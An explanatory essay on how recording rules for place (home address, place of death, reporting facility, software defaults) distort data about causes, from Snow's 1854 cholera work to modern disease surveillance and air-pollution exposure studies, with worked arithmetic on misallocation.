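# How the Place Where Data Is Recorded Distorts What Models Learn About Causes

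## The different places an event can be recorded, and why the choice matters

Most records of events include a place. A death certificate lists a district, a crime report lists a street address, and a computer system's log lists the step at which a task failed. Someone has to choose which place to record, because the cause of an event, the event itself and the person who notices it are often in different places. Statisticians and developers of machine-learning models, which use patterns in past data to predict new cases, then compare the number of events recorded under each place. If those counts depend more on the choice of place than on the causes, a model can learn to attribute harm to one place when it began in another. Epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads, were working around this problem in the 1850s.

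Around the start of September 1854, cholera killed more than five hundred people in ten days within 250 yards of one street corner in Soho, in central London. The physician John Snow, who suspected the water from the public pump in Broad Street, described the outbreak in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855). His account includes a death at West End, a part of Hampstead that was miles from the pump and had no other cholera at the time. London's weekly return of deaths listed it under the district of Hampstead. The victim was a percussion-cap maker's widow, aged 59, who died on 2 September after sixteen hours of cholera.

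Snow traced the cause by asking her son. She had not been near Broad Street for many months, but she preferred the water of its pump, and a cart that went from Broad Street to West End every day brought her a large bottle of it. She drank from Thursday's bottle that evening and again on Friday, fell ill on Friday evening and died on Saturday. A niece who was visiting drank the same water, went home to a healthy part of Islington and died of cholera there, again with no other cases nearby. Snow thought these circumstances perhaps the most conclusive evidence he had. It is easy to see why: the two women had not been breathing Soho's air or living in its crowded rooms, and the water was the obvious thing they shared with the people dying there. (A servant at West End drank it too and escaped with diarrhoea, so the water did not kill everyone who touched it.)

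Anyone using only the returns would have counted one death in Hampstead and one in Islington, and linked neither to the pump. The same problem affected a larger number of deaths among people who worked in the district. A percussion-cap factory in Broad Street kept two tubs of pump water for its roughly two hundred workers, eighteen of whom died at home. Another 105 people from the district died in hospitals. In the Poland Street workhouse, only five of the 535 inmates died of cholera, but the workhouse also took in people who were already ill, so a count by place of death would have made an unusually safe building look more dangerous than it was.

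Snow mapped hospital deaths at the houses where the attacks began, when he could find the address. But the location of a house did not always show which pump its residents drank from. Of the 83 deaths he first looked into, ten happened in houses clearly nearer to another pump. In five of these cases, the families told him they always sent to Broad Street because they preferred the water. Three more of the dead were children who went to school near the Broad Street pump. If Snow had assigned each death to the nearest pump, he would have attributed to other pumps eight deaths that the Broad Street pump probably caused.

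### One event, seven places

Suppose a woman eats contaminated shellfish while travelling and falls ill a day later. Her case could be recorded under at least seven places.

| Place | What it means | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Where the thing that brought the event about acted on the person or system | The restaurant where she ate |
| Occurrence | Where the event itself happened | The office where she fell ill |
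| Discovery | Where someone first noticed what it was | The clinic whose doctor recognised the infection |
| Report | Where someone told the authority that keeps the record | The health office that took the doctor's call |
| Treatment | Where she received care | The hospital that admitted her |
| Residence | Where she lives | Her home address |
| Software default | What a program fills in when the answer is missing or ambiguous | The first county in an alphabetical list |

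A *recording rule* is the convention, in a manual or in software, that determines which of these places is entered in the data as the event's *place of record*. *Misallocation* means recording an event under a place other than its place of cause.

When a cause travels, as it did in the widow's case, "place of cause" has to mean its source. The water made her ill at West End, and a clerk who recorded exactly where she drank it would still have written Hampstead. But the contamination came from Broad Street, and that was the only place anyone could have stopped it.

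Misallocation in this sense can happen without anyone making a mistake. The Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists' *Revised Guidelines for Determining Residency for Disease Notification Purposes* explain that health departments in the United States generally assign cases of infectious disease to the place where the patient lives, wherever the exposure happened. The shellfish case would be counted in the woman's home county even if every official involved knew about the restaurant.

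Police forces have the same difficulty with crimes that cross a boundary, and the Scottish Government's *Scottish Crime Recording Standard* for 2026 to 2027 sets several rules for them. Officers record an offence committed by telephone or internet where the victim received the message, and change this to the place it was sent from only if they have evidence of a specific location. If a fraudster is somewhere in England but nobody can establish where, officers record the crime at the victim's home address. If a crime happens on a flight within the UK and its position is unclear, it is recorded in the area the aircraft left from. If someone standing on a public road throws a missile at a passenger train and damages it, the railway's own police force records the offence, because the location of the victim or property determines which force does so.

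These rules make sense for running a police service, because some force has to look after the victim and preserve the evidence, and the victim's location is usually the only one known. A map of the resulting records would help in planning support for people who receive threats online, but it would be of almost no use for finding the people who send them.

### Predicting the records and preventing the events

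A model trained on misallocated records can still predict very well. In 1854, the Middlesex Hospital would have been a good guess for where the next week's cholera deaths would occur, and a hospital manager counting beds needs exactly that forecast. But closing the hospital would have saved nobody from cholera. Data that work well for predicting where the next records will appear, if everything goes on as before, can be a poor guide to how intervening in a particular place would affect the events themselves.

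Jacquez (2004), in *Current practices in the spatial analysis of cancer*, distinguishes models of data from models of process. Models of data, such as regressions on location, serve for prediction, and their form carries no information about causes. Models of process build in an understanding of how the system works, and researchers can use them to assess a proposed change to it. In one of Jacquez's examples, researchers in New York State found a statistically significant excess of leukaemia and lymphoma near several wells through which industrial sites had put the solvent TCE into the ground water. That result did not establish that TCE caused the cancers, or even that the people living near the wells had taken in more TCE than anyone else.

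The place where an event is recorded is sometimes a fair stand-in for the place where it was caused. According to Jacquez, the home address works for cancer only if people have lived there for at least as long as the disease takes to appear, and the exposure happens in the home or the streets around it. Household radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, fits these conditions, but an exposure at work does not.

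Changing something at a place and watching what follows is the most direct test, but the result can be hard to interpret. Snow presented his findings to the parish Board of Guardians on 7 September, and the pump's handle was removed the next day. But by his own account, more than three-quarters of the inhabitants of the worst streets had left within six days of the outbreak's start, so deaths there would have fallen even if the handle had stayed on. The case against the pump rests much more on the widow, the niece and the interviews than on what happened after 8 September.

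### How misallocation changes a comparison

Suppose two districts, A and B, have 10,000 people each. The true risk of some illness is 2% in A and 1% in B, so A has 200 cases and B has 100. Some cases are recorded under the wrong district, and the *misallocation share*, *m*, is the fraction of one district's cases recorded under the other.

| What happens to the records | Cases under A | Cases under B | Ratio of A to B |
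|---|---|---|---|
| Every case in the right district | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 20% of each district's cases go to the other | 180 | 120 | 1.5 |
| 30% of A's cases go to B, none the other way | 140 | 160 | 0.9 |
| 30% of B's cases go to A, none the other way | 230 | 70 | 3.3 |

Suppose the error is even, meaning that clerks pick the wrong district at random and at the same rate for both districts. A then loses 40 cases and gains 20, while B loses 20 and gains 40, so the gap between them shrinks from 100 cases to 60. In general, if *m* is the share of each district's cases recorded in the other, the gap shrinks to 100 × (1 − 2*m*). The recorded gap is too small, but A still has more recorded cases than B as long as *m* is below one half.

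A one-way error has no such safeguard. If only A's cases are recorded in the wrong district, A's count falls to 200 × (1 − *m*) and B's rises to 100 + 200*m*. The two counts are equal at *m* = 25%, and above that B looks more dangerous even though it is safer. If only B's cases are recorded in the wrong district, the difference looks larger than it is. More data would not help in either case, since records collected under the same rule would have the same bias.

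The general term for this is *differential error*, which means misallocation whose rate differs between the groups or places being compared. Epidemiologists often use the term more narrowly. In *Information bias*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency (IARC), an error in recording people's exposure is differential when its rate varies with whether they have the disease. If the rate is the same for people with and without the disease, and the exposure is recorded as yes or no, the error weakens the apparent association on average, though a single study can still overstate it by chance.

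Amarillo, Texas, straddles two counties, Potter and Randall, which had almost equal populations of about 106,000 in 1998. That year, the age-adjusted death rate in the state's figures was 702 per 100,000 in Potter and about half that in Randall. In *Place-of-residence errors on death certificates for two contiguous U. S. counties*, Pierce and Denison (2006) checked the addresses on 354 of the year's death certificates against maps and tax records. They found that 16 of the 111 people who had lived in Randall (14.4%) were recorded as Potter residents, while only 2 of the 243 Potter residents (0.8%) were recorded as living in Randall.

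Pierce and Denison suspect that a software default caused errors in the recorded county. Local funeral homes filled in the county, and when they were unsure they often used internet programs that worked from the postal code. Where a code covered parts of both counties, some of these programs defaulted to the one that came first alphabetically, which was Potter rather than Randall. Consistent with this, 15 of the 18 errors involved postal codes shared by both counties. Funeral homes from outside the area, which had less reason to know the county line, handled 8% of the certificates but made 39% of the county errors.

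This is the last row of the table, in which the healthier district loses cases and the gap widens. Pierce and Denison estimate that about 65 of Potter's 1,183 recorded deaths belonged to Randall. Counting them in Randall would move Potter from first to third among the 33 large Texas counties in crude death rate, and Randall from 25th to 20th. It would also cut the ratio of Potter's deaths to Randall's from 2.0 to about 1.7. The default therefore explains only part of the difference. Potter was also the poorer county, judging by unemployment, and had more than four times as many nursing-home beds.

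Error that occurs equally among sick and healthy people is not always harmless. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (Cooper, Powers and colleagues, 2026) repeats the rule that such error weakens associations on average, but lists exceptions, such as when errors in exposure and illness are correlated because both were reported on the same questionnaire. According to *Bias magnification in ecologic studies*, this kind of error in individual exposure also exaggerates an association when researchers compare area averages. The error makes the areas' average exposures look more alike but doesn't change their disease rates, so the same difference in disease seems to come from a smaller difference in exposure.

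District counts have a further weakness when the districts differ in size. If district A has only 1,000 people and B still has 10,000, the same risks of 2% and 1% produce 20 cases in A and 100 in B. If 20% of each district's cases are recorded in the other, A ends up with 36 cases and B with 84, and the apparent risks are 3.6% and 0.84%. The ratio rises from 2 to more than 4, although the error rate is the same in both districts. The textbook rule assumes that the error moves sick and healthy people alike. Here only the sick are recorded in the wrong district, while the census still counts the healthy where they live, and a small district next to a large one gains far more cases than it loses.

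Researchers usually have to guess whether an error is spread evenly, because the records that would show it are missing. Snow could not find the original addresses of some people who had died in hospitals or elsewhere in London, so he assumed that these cases were distributed over the district in the same proportions as the known ones. Eighteen of the deaths outside the district were traced to a single workplace, the cap factory, which is a reason to doubt his assumption. This doubt does little to weaken Snow's conclusion, because the factory served water from the pump, and a cluster of deaths there strengthens the case against the pump.

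A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which a model's output changes the data its developers next train it on. An error can then grow with every round instead of staying the same size. For example, police may send patrols to the district with the most recorded crime, and the patrols then record more crime there.

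## Deaths in hospitals and asylums: England in 1911 and Canada in the 1930s

Seriously ill people often leave home for care, and many die outside the district where they lived. If officials count each death where it happens, a district with a large hospital, workhouse or asylum records the deaths of patients from surrounding districts. Most of these patients are not counted in its population, so its death rate rises. Their home districts still count them as residents but do not record their deaths, and so look healthier than they are. Each error runs in one direction, and together they can reverse a comparison between districts, as happened in London around 1911.

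Jackson (1912) reported in *Annual report of the Medical Officer of Health for the year 1911* that 41% of deaths in Fulham, in west London, took place in institutions in 1911. Workhouses and their infirmaries, which took in the poor, accounted for 24.2%, public asylums for 3.1% and hospitals for the rest. In Finsbury, a more crowded borough on the edge of the City, the share was 55.7%, up from about 40% in 1901, according to Thomas (1912) in *Report on the public health of Finsbury for the year 1911*. Most of these Finsbury residents died outside the borough, many in a poor-law infirmary in Highgate.

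| 1911 | Finsbury | Fulham |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated population | 87,566 | 153,284 |
| Deaths registered in the borough | 839 | 2,019 |
| Rate per 1,000 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| Deaths belonging to the borough by residence | 1,697 | 2,228 |
| Rate per 1,000 | 19.4 | 14.5 |

Finsbury looked healthier than Fulham when deaths were counted where they were registered. Counting by residence removed the deaths of 67 non-residents and added those of more than 900 Finsbury residents who had died elsewhere. This doubled Finsbury's death rate and put it a third above Fulham's.

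The same correction made little difference to London as a whole. The London County Council adjusted the death and population figures for 1901 to 1910 to account for institutions, and no age group's death rate changed by more than 6.6%. Presumably most patients who left their borough stayed within the county.

### The rules for transferable deaths

The Registrar-General, the official in charge of civil registration in England and Wales, was changing the national rule at this time. In the annual report for 1910, the Registrar-General (1912) described a new system for assigning deaths in institutions to the area where the person had usually lived, and explained that the growing share of such deaths had made it necessary. The system depended on county medical officers, who did the work voluntarily and in return got copies of the records affecting their own areas.

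A *transferable death* was the death of someone who had a fixed or usual residence in England or Wales but died in another district. When someone died in a hospital, asylum, workhouse or nursing home, officials assigned the death to the district where the person lived when admitted. If a patient had moved directly from one institution to another, officials used the address at the first admission. If the patient had no fixed residence, the death stayed with the institution's district. If a baby was born in an institution and died there within a year, officials assigned the death to the parent's district. Almshouses, which were permanent homes for the old and poor, did not count as institutions for this purpose.

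For deaths from violence, which included accidents, officials tried four places in order:

1. The district where the person lived.
2. If they did not know it, or the person had no fixed home, the district where the accident happened.
3. Failing that, the district where the person died.
4. Failing that, the district where someone found the body.

So the place of cause came second, and officials used it only when they had no home address.

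The rules depended on a true address. In one of Thomas's examples, a man of 28 who had given an address in Finsbury died at Folkestone, on the Kent coast, in February 1911, and his death was about to be assigned to the borough. Thomas's department enquired and found that the address was a business premises where nobody lived, and that the man had never lived in Finsbury. Someone refused to give his permanent address, so the department could not establish which district the death belonged to.

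Other people had a reason to give a Finsbury address, because the borough's infirmary in Highgate took Finsbury residents and was known among the poor of north London for treating consumptives kindly. The *Annual report on the public health of Finsbury for the year 1910* describes a tuberculosis patient there who gave the address of a Finsbury lodging house where nobody knew him. He kept to his story at first, but after a second letter he admitted that he had lived in Hampstead for years and had slept at the lodging house for one night to get into the infirmary. The *Annual report on the public health of Finsbury for the year 1912* records that many consumptives said openly that they had "tried the lot" and preferred Finsbury's infirmary.

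The Hampstead man's address was false, and an enquiry could correct it. But when a sick person really had moved to Finsbury a few weeks before admission, the rules counted the death as Finsbury's, and nobody had made a mistake. The infirmary's good reputation drew such people to the borough and so raised its death rate. Patients were responding to the infirmary and not to the published figures, so this was not a feedback loop.

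The staff who wrote down the addresses had little reason to check them. In earlier years, districts had sometimes fought in court over which of them a pauper belonged to. By 1913 a common fund for London had made the question almost irrelevant to poor-law officers, according to the *Annual report on the public health of Finsbury for the year 1913*, and nearly all the addresses that the borough could not verify came from poor-law institutions. Wrong addresses made work for the borough's health department, which had to write the letters.

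Thomas also tried to find out where cases of pulmonary tuberculosis, then known as phthisis, had begun. The department asked how long each person had lived in Finsbury and how long they had been ill. A case belonged to the borough "by residence" if the person had lived there for five years, which Thomas admitted was an arbitrary period. It belonged "by infection" if the illness seemed to have started after the person arrived.

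Of the 159 phthisis deaths assigned to Finsbury in 1911, Thomas counted 90 as Finsbury cases on both tests and 14 by infection only. Forty people already had definite signs of the disease when they came and had lived there for less than five years. Nine addresses were false. After adding some doubtful cases and deaths in lodging houses, Thomas counted 115 deaths that could reasonably be linked to the borough, or 1.31 per 1,000 people. The Registrar-General's rate for Finsbury was 1.87, and the rate for the whole county was 1.35.

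These figures don't show that Finsbury was slightly better than the London average, because the county's figure had no such deductions. Thomas also began with deaths already credited to Finsbury, so the enquiry could remove people who had brought the disease with them but could not find those who had caught it in Finsbury and moved away. And tuberculosis can lie dormant for years, so the place where symptoms first appeared is a poor guide to where the person was infected. Still, 40 of the 159 people who died were already ill when they arrived in Finsbury, which is good evidence that residence at admission was a weak stand-in for the place of cause.

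### Canada's rules and the arithmetic behind them

Canada addressed the same problem two decades later. *Allocation of Births and Deaths by Place of Residence* (1938), published by the Dominion Bureau of Statistics, the national statistics office, describes the solution. The Bureau compiled figures by place of residence, from 1935 for deaths and from 1936 for births, alongside the older figures by place of occurrence.

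The Bureau knew that residence was recorded less accurately than place of death. Local registrars could accept only events from their own districts, which provided a check on the place of death, but there was no similar check on the home address. People who had taken lodgings in a city for treatment gave that address as their home. Those living just outside a large city ignored its boundary, and country people gave their post office.

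Since 1924 the Bureau had offered a simpler remedy by publishing tables that showed each town's non-resident deaths separately. Readers could subtract these deaths, but they could not tell how many of a town's own residents had died elsewhere. That number might be small for a big city with its own hospitals, but it would not be small for tuberculosis, or for neighbouring cities such as Winnipeg and St. Boniface that used each other's hospitals. A small town might take in patients from the countryside and send its own to the city, and the Bureau thought such a town's death rates excluding non-residents were "at best very doubtful".

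A committee formed in 1930 considered separate rules for different causes of death but chose a single test for all of them, the "usual place of abode". The Dominion Bureau of Statistics states in a note to the rules that they were not meant to find where the fatal disease originated, which it left as "a subject for special enquiry if desired". Thomas's study of tuberculosis was such an enquiry, and it shows why a national office would not want to do one for every death.

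For most purposes, the Bureau used the census definition of residence. It assigned patients in ordinary hospitals and pupils at boarding schools to their home addresses, and nurses who slept in a hospital to the hospital. It counted prisoners, orphans in homes and old people in homes for the aged as residents of the institution. If the Bureau could not establish a residence, or the person lived abroad, it counted the death where it happened.

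The main exception was for tuberculosis sanatoria, mental hospitals, hospitals for epileptics, institutions for people then called feeble-minded, and homes for incurables. The census counted their inmates as local residents, but the Bureau assigned their deaths to the places they had come from. This seems inconsistent, but the Bureau justified it in a footnote.

Let *P* be the population of a municipality without the inmates who came from outside, and *D* the deaths in that population. Let *p* be the number of those inmates, and *d* the deaths among them. The rate the Bureau wanted is *D*/*P*. But the census gave the population as *P* + *p*, so the Bureau could only choose whether to divide *D* + *d* or *D* by it. Suppose the inmates die at a higher rate than everyone else. Counting their deaths then makes the rate too high by

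(*D* + *d*)/(*P* + *p*) − *D*/*P* = (*Pd* − *Dp*) / [*P*(*P* + *p*)]

and leaving them out makes it too low by

*D*/*P* − *D*/(*P* + *p*) = *Dp* / [*P*(*P* + *p*)].

The denominators are the same, so the first error is larger when *Pd* − *Dp* is greater than *Dp*. Rearranged, the condition is

*d*/*p* > 2*D*/*P*.

Therefore, whenever inmates die at more than twice the rate of the other residents, counting their deaths locally does more harm than leaving them out.

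In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 100 die each year, so the true death rate is 10 per 1,000. The town also has an asylum with 500 inmates from elsewhere, 50 of whom die each year. If the inmates are counted in the population, the calculated rate is 14.3 per 1,000 with their deaths included (150/10,500) and 9.5 with their deaths excluded (100/10,500). Including the deaths gives the larger error because the inmates' death rate is 10%, far above the 2% threshold at which the two errors would be equal. At that threshold, ten inmates would die, and the rate would be about half a death per 1,000 too high with their deaths included and too low by the same amount without them.

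The same condition holds for the places that the inmates left. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, including 500 in a distant asylum, and 100 deaths, including 50 in the asylum. The census records only 9,500 people in the town. Assigning the 50 asylum deaths to the town gives a death rate of 10.5 per 1,000, and leaving them at the asylum gives 5.3, while the true rate is again 10.

The Bureau thought it safe to assume that the listed institutions met the condition, but gave no figures to show this. The assumption is plausible for sanatoria and homes for incurables. But homes for the aged would very likely meet the condition too, and the Bureau did not reassign their deaths. For institutions with an unusual mix of ages, it recommended standardisation, which means recalculating death rates as if the populations being compared had the same age structure.

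A more direct solution is to correct the population as well as the deaths. In 1911, the instructions printed with Jackson's table for Fulham allowed the medical officer to subtract the average number of inmates who did not belong to a district from its population if large institutions seriously affected its figures. In the asylum town, that gives 100 deaths among 10,000 people, which is the true rate. In Finsbury, Thomas made the opposite adjustment, adding residents who were in institutions elsewhere, and the death rate fell from 19.4 to 18.9.

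### Errors in the address, and present practice

A residence rule depends on accurate addresses, and their accuracy can depend on who writes them down. In Amarillo, Pierce and Denison found the wrong county on 11 of 326 certificates (3.4%) from local funeral homes and on 7 of 28 (25%) from funeral homes outside the area. This is differential error between two groups of the dead defined only by the choice of undertaker. The second figure is very rough because it is based on only 28 certificates, and a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 43% would fit it. Pierce and Denison recommended checking each address against tax or census records, and noted that some states already used software to work out the county from the street address.

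England and Wales still count deaths by usual residence. According to the Office for National Statistics' *User guide to mortality statistics* (2025), until 1993 rules determined which address to use when the deceased had more than one. Since then the informant, the person who registers the death, has chosen. When there is no address, as in about 0.1% of cases, the office uses the place of death, as the Canadian Bureau did.

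The United States also usually counts deaths by residence, and states send each other copies of death records for each other's residents. The New Jersey Department of Health's *Vital Statistics by Residence* warns that some of these records can be missing because of limited resources, and that people still give a postal address instead of the address where they live. In a small county, recording one or two newborn deaths under the wrong address can noticeably change the infant death rate.

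The rules for deaths in long-stay institutions have changed. The State of Oklahoma's *completing the personal information*, a guide to filling in death certificates, defines a nursing home, mental institution or penitentiary as the place of residence of anyone who was living there. English officials in 1911 would have assigned the nursing-home and asylum deaths to the patients' earlier addresses. Under a rule like Oklahoma's, a county with many nursing-home beds, such as Potter, will tend to have a high crude death rate even if every certificate is correct.

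For some questions, the place of occurrence is the better choice. The New Jersey Department of Health's *Vital Statistics by Occurrence* gives the examples of motor vehicle deaths, where a count by place can help find dangerous stretches of road, and births, where it shows which hospitals mothers use. But even for road deaths, the place of death can be the wrong one to use. If a driver crashes in one county and dies in a hospital in the next, a count by place of death puts the case in the hospital's county instead of the one with the dangerous road.

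## Infections and pollution recorded at the home address

Health departments usually record infections under the patient's home address, so a map of cases can mislead anyone looking for the source. Valley fever (coccidioidomycosis) in Arizona is a recent example. People catch this lung infection by breathing in spores from a soil fungus, and 95% of the state's mapped cases are in the Sonoran Desert region in the south-west, around Phoenix and Tucson.

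In *Regional Increases in Incidence of Coccidioidomycosis (Valley Fever)*, Kruger, Ruberto and colleagues (2026) sorted 126,982 cases from 2005 to 2022 into six regions by where the patients lived. The two northernmost regions had the largest relative increases in incidence.

| Region | Yearly cases per 100,000, 2005–2007 | Yearly cases per 100,000, 2020–2022 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonoran Desert | 71.2 | 158.6 | 2.2 |
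| Mojave Desert | 16.8 | 75.8 | 4.5 |
| Plateaus | 5.6 | 37.0 | 6.6 |

The Plateaus region is cooler and wetter than the deserts, and experts had generally thought it less suitable for the fungus. The fungus may be spreading there, but if a resident breathes in spores on a trip to Phoenix, the case still counts as a Plateaus case, so Kruger and colleagues could not separate local infections from those caught on trips. They cite a 2022 study in which fungus samples from patients in northern Arizona grouped with those from patients in the counties around Phoenix and Tucson, which suggests that some of the northern patients caught the disease in the south.

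If every Plateaus case came from a trip to the Sonoran Desert and people's travel habits had not changed, the Plateaus rate would have risen in step with the desert's, from 5.6 to roughly 12.5 per 100,000. The recorded rate was 37, so something else must have changed too. Residents may have travelled more, doctors may have tested more of them, the population may have aged, or the fungus may have moved in. We can't tell from home addresses which of these happened, but the right response depends on it, because controlling dust around a northern town would not protect people who catch the disease in Phoenix.

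The northern figures are also uncertain, because the Plateaus had only 520 cases in 18 years and the analysis left out the 17% of Arizona's cases that had no residence information, including those of people from tribal lands.

### The clinic, the office and the village centre

During Lebanon's cholera outbreak of 2022 and 2023, the health ministry's software stored both the patient's residence and the health facility that reported the case, but it could map only the facility. Jouny, Sweidan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating DHIS2 and R for Enhanced Cholera Surveillance in Lebanon*, compared the two locations for 5,953 cases that facilities had entered. The facility was in the patient's home district in 84.5% of cases, in a neighbouring district in 8.6%, and further away in 6.9%. The software's map therefore put 925 people in a district where they did not live. The differences were most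 notable in remote regions and the suburbs of Beirut, probably because of where patients went for care. During the outbreak, ministry staff mapped residences by hand every day, and Jouny and colleagues later wrote a program to do it.

The 84.5% figure measures how often two recorded places agreed, but the cause of the illness may have been somewhere else. Snow's Hampstead widow fell ill and died at home, so she would have counted as a match. Some of the Lebanese patients may not have had cholera, since almost half the records had too little clinical detail to check against the case definition.

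Germany's surveillance system has a separate entry for the county of infection, which should solve the problem. In *Electronic Outbreak Surveillance in Germany*, Hauri, Westbrock and colleagues (2011) checked how well this entry worked in 155 hospital outbreaks of norovirus, a stomach infection, in the state of Hesse in 2007. Hospital outbreaks make a good test because the county of infection is known to be the one where the hospital stands.

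When a patient lived in a different county from the hospital, the health office investigating the outbreak had to forward the details to the office in the patient's home county, which entered them. All the software programs filled in the entering office's own county as the default county of infection, and staff had to notice this and change it. Of 820 forwarded cases with a single county of infection, 199 (24%) had the wrong county recorded, mostly that of the office that had entered the data.

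These 199 cases were only about 6% of all cases in the outbreaks, because the default was correct whenever the patient lived in the same county as the hospital. But the error always moved infections from counties whose hospitals treated patients from elsewhere to the counties where those patients lived. A routine check for missing data would not have found the problem, since more than 99% of the cases had a county of infection recorded, which Hauri and colleagues also attribute to the default.

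Removing the default might not be enough. The question of whether a patient was in hospital had no default answer, yet an estimated 47% of the entries were wrong, because many staff thought it meant admitted *because of* norovirus. Hauri and colleagues recommended that the office investigating an outbreak enter all of its cases directly, which would have required a change in the law. This would also have helped with missing patients. In 53 of the outbreaks, the national database was missing a total of 367 patients who lived outside the outbreak county, because nobody had entered them or because their records had lost the number linking them to the outbreak.

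Some records name a place but give no exact location, so researchers have to choose a point to map. *Co-Endemic Zoonoses, Divergent Dynamics* (Karakullukçu, Dilaver and colleagues, 2026) covers two diseases in Gümüşhane, a mountainous province in north-eastern Türkiye: Crimean–Congo haemorrhagic fever, which is mainly spread by ticks, and brucellosis, which people catch from livestock and unpasteurised dairy products. The surveillance records gave the patient's village or neighbourhood, so the researchers placed every case at the centre of that area.

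They then used the Knox test, which counts the pairs of cases that are close together in both space and time. To estimate how many pairs to expect by chance, they kept the locations fixed and shuffled the dates 9,999 times. The fever had 22% more pairs within 10 km and 30 days than expected. But any two patients from the same village had identical coordinates, so the distance between them was recorded as zero. When the researchers left out these pairs, the excess fell to 12%. For brucellosis, the excess within 5 km and 30 days fell from 51% to 40% and was no longer statistically significant.

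Karakullukçu and colleagues conclude that the shared coordinates may have inflated the clustering, though it is hard to know by how much. Two households in the same village are usually less than 5 km apart, so exact addresses would have kept most of these pairs. Leaving them out discards any real outbreak within a village. Using the home as the location may be a bigger problem, because a shepherd can be bitten on a distant pasture, and cheese from one village can infect someone in a town. The records contained no information about either kind of exposure.

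### Working out where someone was infected

Investigators can also ask where each patient had been, as Snow did. In July 2025 an outbreak of chikungunya, a viral fever spread by mosquitoes, began in Foshan, in southern China. By 1 September the surrounding province of Guangdong had more than 10,000 confirmed cases. In *The cross-city mobility patterns and incubation period of the early-stage chikungunya fever*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 400 patients who had probably caught the virus in one city and were reported in another.

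Two field epidemiologists independently reviewed where each patient had lived and travelled and when the patient could have been exposed, and settled disagreements by discussion. They generally assigned the infection to a place where the virus was known to be spreading while the patient was there. If several places were possible, they compared the dates of the visits with the course of the epidemic in each. If they still couldn't decide, they left the patient out of any analysis that needed the place of infection.

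The incubation period, the time between infection and the first symptoms, narrows the search for where a patient was infected. Huang and colleagues estimated a median of 5.4 days, with 95% of patients falling ill between 2.5 and 11.4 days after infection. Someone who fell ill on 20 August was therefore probably bitten between about 9 and 17 August, and an investigator can usually ignore cities visited before or after that. The median was also 5.4 days among the 42 patients whose possible exposure lasted less than 24 hours, which dated their infection to within a day.

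By this method, 328 of the 400 infections came from Foshan and 52 from Guangzhou, the provincial capital. A count by place of report would have been very different, because 42% of the 296 patients who stayed within the province were reported in Guangzhou after catching the virus in another city. Guangzhou is the province's medical centre, and many patients travelled there soon after they fell ill. Its records therefore included some people who had gone there only for treatment, as the records of districts with large hospitals did in 1911.

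This approach took two trained people and a detailed report on every patient, so it would be hard to extend to all 10,000 cases. It also excludes the people with the most complicated journeys, who may be important in spreading the virus. Huang and colleagues could not calculate the risk to a traveller because nobody knew how many people had travelled between the cities.

The rule is also somewhat circular. If a patient visited both Foshan and a second city where the virus was spreading unnoticed, the epidemiologists would assign the infection to Foshan because only Foshan had a known outbreak. The second city's outbreak would stay hidden. This probably mattered little in 2025, when Foshan was the centre of a very large outbreak, but it would matter more in an epidemic with many small sources.

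### Pollution at home and along the day's route

Pollution researchers often know who fell ill but must estimate what each person was exposed to. They usually use the outdoor pollution at the home address, which is often the only location they have. Studies of other neighbourhood features also rely on fixed locations. *Reconsidering movement and exposure* (Campbell, Marek and Hobbs, 2021) cites a review of 113 studies of food shops and obesity, 89% of which measured exposure around a fixed location or within a fixed area.

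The geographer Mei-Po Kwan calls the general difficulty the *uncertain geographic context problem*. Under Kwan's definition, findings about how an area affects people can depend on how researchers draw the area and on how far it differs from the area that really affected them (*How GIS can help address the uncertain geographic context problem*, 2012). For example, one researcher might count the fast-food shops in a person's census tract and another those within a kilometre of the person's home, and they could reach different conclusions about the same people with the same illnesses. The timing is also uncertain, because researchers seldom know when people were in an area or for how long. In the German outbreaks there was a correct county to compare the records with, but here there is often no agreement on which area is correct.

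Daily movement also tends to bring people's exposure closer to the average. People who live in the most polluted part of a city mostly go to cleaner places when they leave home, because most other places are cleaner, while people from the cleanest part mostly go to dirtier ones. Kwan (2018), in *The Neighborhood Effect Averaging Problem (NEAP)*, calls this *neighbourhood effect averaging*. In a Belgian study of mobile phone users that Kwan cites, taking movement into account raised the estimated exposure to nitrogen dioxide, a gas produced by traffic, by 54.5% for people with low exposure at home and lowered it by 33.1% for people with high exposure at home.

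Kwan argues that studies based on the home address will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of the neighbourhood on health. Whether this is right depends on what "effect" means. Let *h* be the pollution at someone's home, *μ* the city's average and *w* the share of time the person spends at home. If the places they visit are average ones, then

exposure = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*μ*.

Suppose that *w* is 0.75, the city's average is 30 micrograms per cubic metre, and two neighbourhoods have levels of 40 and 20. The residents' real exposures are 37.5 and 22.5, a difference of 15 rather than 20. If each extra microgram causes 2 more cases of an illness per 10,000 people, the more polluted neighbourhood will have 30 more cases per 10,000. A researcher using home addresses would divide these 30 cases by 20 and get 1.5 cases per microgram, which is 25% too low. A planner who knew the true figure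 of 2 but applied it to the pollution at people's homes would predict 40 extra cases, which is a third too high.

So averaging exaggerates the harm predicted from a map of pollution at people's homes, which fits Kwan's argument, but makes each microgram look less harmful than it is. Published estimates support the second point. *Methods for Assessing Long-Term Exposures to Outdoor Air Pollutants* reports that using only the home address lowered the estimated effects of nitrogen dioxide by about 15% in Basel, 16% in Vancouver and 30% in southern California.

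However, the places people visit do not always have average pollution levels. *Mobility-driven estimate reveals elevated air pollution exposure and socioeconomic disparities* found that people in Boston were generally exposed to more fine-particle pollution when they were away from home, though the average weekday difference was only about 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre. If a city's jobs and main roads are in its most polluted area, travel can raise almost everyone's exposure.

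### When the home address is good enough

Many epidemiologists reply that these errors make little difference to the results of large studies. The most direct way to test how well the home address measures exposure is to track people. In *Comparison of residential and mobility-integrated air pollution exposures*, de Hoogh, Flückiger and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 700 people in Switzerland and the Netherlands, who carried GPS trackers and kept diaries for two weeks. They combined each person's route with pollution maps for each hour of the day, and compared the resulting exposure with the pollution at the person's home.

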